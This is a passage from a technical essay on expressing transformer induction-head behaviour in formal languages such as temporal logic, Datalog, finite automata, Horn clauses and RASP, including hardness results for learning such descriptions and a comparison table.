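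The first-order rule needs one more condition, `and no w between y and x has token(w,t)`. No finite set of Datalog rules can express this condition without negation or recursion. Each rule mentions a fixed number of positions, so a long enough gap between `y` and `x` contains a position that the rule doesn't mention. If we change the token there to the current token, the rule still applies and gives the old answer. A recursive program can check the gap one position at a time, provided it can test whether two tokens differ.

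In temporal logic, P alone no longer works. An automaton for this version switches back and forth between "B last followed A" and "C last followed A", and the logic with only P can't describe an automaton that returns to a state it has left. By Li and Cotterell's theorem, fixed-precision softmax transformers with strict masks and no positional encodings can therefore find a unique earlier occurrence at every length, but not the most recent of several. The operator "since" solves the problem. If Y means "at the previous position", the formula

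$$A \wedge \bigl((\neg\mathsf{Y}A)\;\mathsf{S}\;(C \wedge \mathsf{Y}A)\bigr)$$

requires a C directly after an A, with no later token directly after an A until now.

The automaton needs no change at all, because a new successor overwrites the old one.

In the RASP program, the second attention step now finds three matches. If it weights them equally, C gets two thirds of the weight and B one third, so averaging gives the most frequent successor without an extra step. Neither first-order logic nor a finite automaton can compare such frequencies when the counts have no limit. To get the most recent successor instead, *The Transformer Cookbook* adds a small bonus to each score, with later positions getting a larger bonus. Suppose a match scores 1, anything else scores 0, and position $j$ gets a bonus of $j/10$. The three matches at positions 2, 4 and 7 then score 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7, and everything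 else scores at most 1.0. Multiplying all the scores by 20 makes the softmax put 99.7 percent of its weight on position 7. The bonus has to stay small enough that a late position without a match can't outscore a match. Longer strings therefore need a smaller bonus per position, which narrows the gap between matches, so the multiplier has to grow.

Real induction heads may match more than one token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match the last $k$ tokens for any $k$. An automaton that matches two tokens instead of one must remember the last successor of each of 16 pairs, which raises the limit on its number of states from 2,500 to about 2.4 trillion.

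### Finding a description

Of the five languages, only Horn clauses and deterministic finite automata have an efficient general learning algorithm. With both membership and equivalence queries, each can be learned in time polynomial in the size of the description. Blum and colleagues recount this result for Horn formulas, and L* achieves it for automata. Neither guarantee helps much if the description is enormous, because a time polynomial in 10 billion states, for example, is still very long.

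Both results depend on membership queries, which let the learner choose its own inputs. Angluin and Kharitonov explain in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that without these queries, predicting Horn formulas is no easier than predicting general CNF, and predicting automata is as hard as certain cryptographic problems. Finding the smallest automaton for a fixed set of examples is NP-hard. A trained network can answer membership queries with little compute, so people who extract descriptions from networks have an advantage over people who only have data.

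For CNF, even this advantage seems to disappear. Angluin and Kharitonov proved that if certain strong one-way functions exist, CNF is predictable with membership queries only if it is also predictable without them. To show that CNF isn't predictable even with queries, we therefore also need a result that rules out learning from examples alone. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) provides one for DNF, assuming that some generators stretch a short random seed into a longer random-looking string, with each output bit depending on only a few bits of the seed. Each example specifies which $k$ seed bits to combine, and its label is the resulting output bit. A DNF formula with at most $2^k$ terms reproduces these labels, so an efficient DNF learner could predict new ones. No learner can predict truly random labels, so this learner would distinguish the generator's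 output from a random string, contradicting the assumption. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives a version of this argument that also covers CNF.

Angluin and Kharitonov also showed that several richer languages are hard to learn even with membership queries, assuming that problems such as breaking RSA encryption are hard. These include general Boolean formulas, unions of finite automata, and constant-depth threshold circuits. For the induction head, a four-state automaton can track whether C last followed A and whether the current token is A. Sixteen of these running side by side, one for each pair of tokens, replace the 468-state automaton. This shorter description is a union of automata, so it belongs to a class with no efficient general learner, although someone who already knows how the job divides into pairs could learn each small automaton separately.

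Constant-depth threshold circuits define TC⁰, the class that bounds what log-precision transformers can compute. It is therefore unlikely that any query-only method can learn everything in this class. C-RASP programs are weaker and might be easier to learn, but there is no general guarantee for learning them either. Huang and colleagues read the weights as well as the outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to their method. Still, nothing guarantees that their search will find a short program when one exists.

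The results for temporal logic concern a different task, finding the smallest formula that separates given positive strings from given negative ones. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, studied every combination of "next", "eventually", "always", "and" and "or". The problem is NP-complete for most of them, including "eventually" with "and", which is essentially the mirror image of the skip-gram rules for attention heads. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, proved that it is NP-complete for full linear temporal logic and two related logics when formulas may contain any number of two-place operators. The "since" formula above has only ten symbols, but there are up to $36^{10}$ formulas of that size over four tokens, or nearly four quadrillion, by the counting argument that Mascle and colleagues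 use for exhaustive search.

The first-order rule for a single earlier occurrence is a conjunctive query, a list of conditions joined by "and". *On the non-efficient PAC learnability of conjunctive queries* (ten Cate, Funk and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can learn such rules from random examples unless RP = NP, which most researchers doubt (RP is a class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve). An efficient algorithm does exist if it can make membership queries, which means choosing examples and being told whether they satisfy the rule. But those examples may contain any collection of facts, such as a position that holds two tokens, which a transformer can't take as input.

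Adding the negation for "most recent" takes us out of this class. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Learning First-Order Logic* (van Bergerem, Grohe and Ritzert, 2021) proves that learning in full first-order logic is at least as hard as checking whether a formula holds in a given structure, which is believed to be intractable in general. *On the Complexity of Inductively Learning Guarded Rules* (2021) reports that finding a consistent first-order Horn clause is harder than NP under standard assumptions. It proves that the problem drops to NP-complete for guarded rules, in which a single condition mentions all the variables, but the induction rule isn't guarded.

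The hardness results for CNF, Boolean formulas, threshold circuits and unions of automata rest on cryptographic assumptions. Those for temporal formulas and conjunctive queries rest on P ≠ NP or its randomized counterpart. None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) does not affect them.

### What each language gives up

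| Language | What it cannot say about a transformer | How researchers find descriptions | How they check them | Strongest case so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horn clauses | That a new token cancels a conclusion, unless negated atoms are in the input | Membership queries and sampled equivalence queries | Sampling against the network; polynomial time between two descriptions | Five rules about gender and occupation that Blum and colleagues found in every run on four models |
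| Propositional formulas | One pattern for all lengths; graded activations, if atoms are only true or false | Cut-offs for neurons, or exact translation of ReLU networks | Sampling and switching off neurons; coNP-complete between two descriptions | The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues tested by switching them off |
| First-order rules | Comparisons between unlimited counts; blended attention | Scores computed from the weights | A few small graphs for monotone graph networks; sampling for attention heads | Exact Datalog programs for monotone graph networks; for transformers, the skip-grams of Friedman and colleagues |
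| Finite automata | Unlimited counts; steps that run in parallel | L*, or grouping of internal states | Sampling or searching hidden states; polynomial time between two descriptions | The 60-state transition tables that Zhang and colleagues found in transformers that write out each state |
| RASP programs | How a learned function inside a line works | Translating the weights, then pruning | Sampling; undecidable between programs in general | The copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted |

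The languages near the ends of this table have opposite strengths. Horn clauses and automata are easy to learn because a few queries can isolate one piece of the description, such as the premise of a clause or the difference between two states. Attention isn't divided into such pieces, because the same few matrices handle every position and every token. A Horn formula or an automaton has to list separately what the matrices do in each case. The full list is very long, and a shortened one is false, like the bracket automata that fail beyond a certain depth.

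RASP and temporal logic describe the operation without expanding it, so their descriptions are short. But comparing two such descriptions may require expanding them. Bergsträßer and colleagues give this as the general reason why more succinct languages have harder decision problems.

This is a tendency rather than a theorem. The first-order rule for a single earlier occurrence is short, fits attention well and belongs to a class that can be learned with membership queries. It loses these advantages only when the task requires finding the most recent occurrence, blending several occurrences or counting them.

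### Programs with propositional lines

Researchers can also combine languages, using one to move information between positions and another to describe what happens at each position. B-RASP, the language that Bergsträßer and colleagues use in their proofs, works this way. Every variable in it is true or false at each position. A line either combines earlier variables with "and", "or" and "not", or looks up a value at the first or last position that meets a propositional condition. For the most recent occurrence, the program is

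```
prev_a(i) = token_a at the latest j < i
out_b(i)  = token_b at the latest j < i
            where, for some a, token_a(i) and prev_a(j)
```

Each token `a` needs one line of the first kind and each token `b` needs one of the second, so four tokens take eight lines and GPT-2's vocabulary takes 100,514. If the atoms are instead the 16 binary digits of a token's number, 32 lines are enough, plus one to signal no match.

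Each condition in such a program has a fixed number of atoms, however long the text is. This removes the main objection to propositional formulas. Comparing two conditions is coNP-complete, but a standard solver can often do it. If two programs agree line by line, they agree as a whole. Programs whose lines differ may still agree as a whole, and deciding whether they do requires solving the general problem, which is EXPSPACE-complete.

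Some lines in extracted programs reduce to true-or-false atoms. Huang and colleagues recovered a program for copying strings with repeated tokens in which one element-wise line combines three neighbouring tokens. The result has one entry for each possible triple, and each entry is an "and" of three atoms. Other lines don't reduce to true-or-false atoms. The bracket program compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, so its element-wise line needs a weighted condition or a logic with intermediate truth values.

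B-RASP also assumes that attention picks exactly one position, whereas softmax spreads weight across positions. An intervention could show how much this difference matters in a particular network. In `BDACBDCBDA`, position 8 holds B, and its stored previous token is C. If we overwrite the stored token with A, the B-RASP program finds its latest match at position 8 and changes its output from C to B. A network that weights all matches equally would split its output between B and C.
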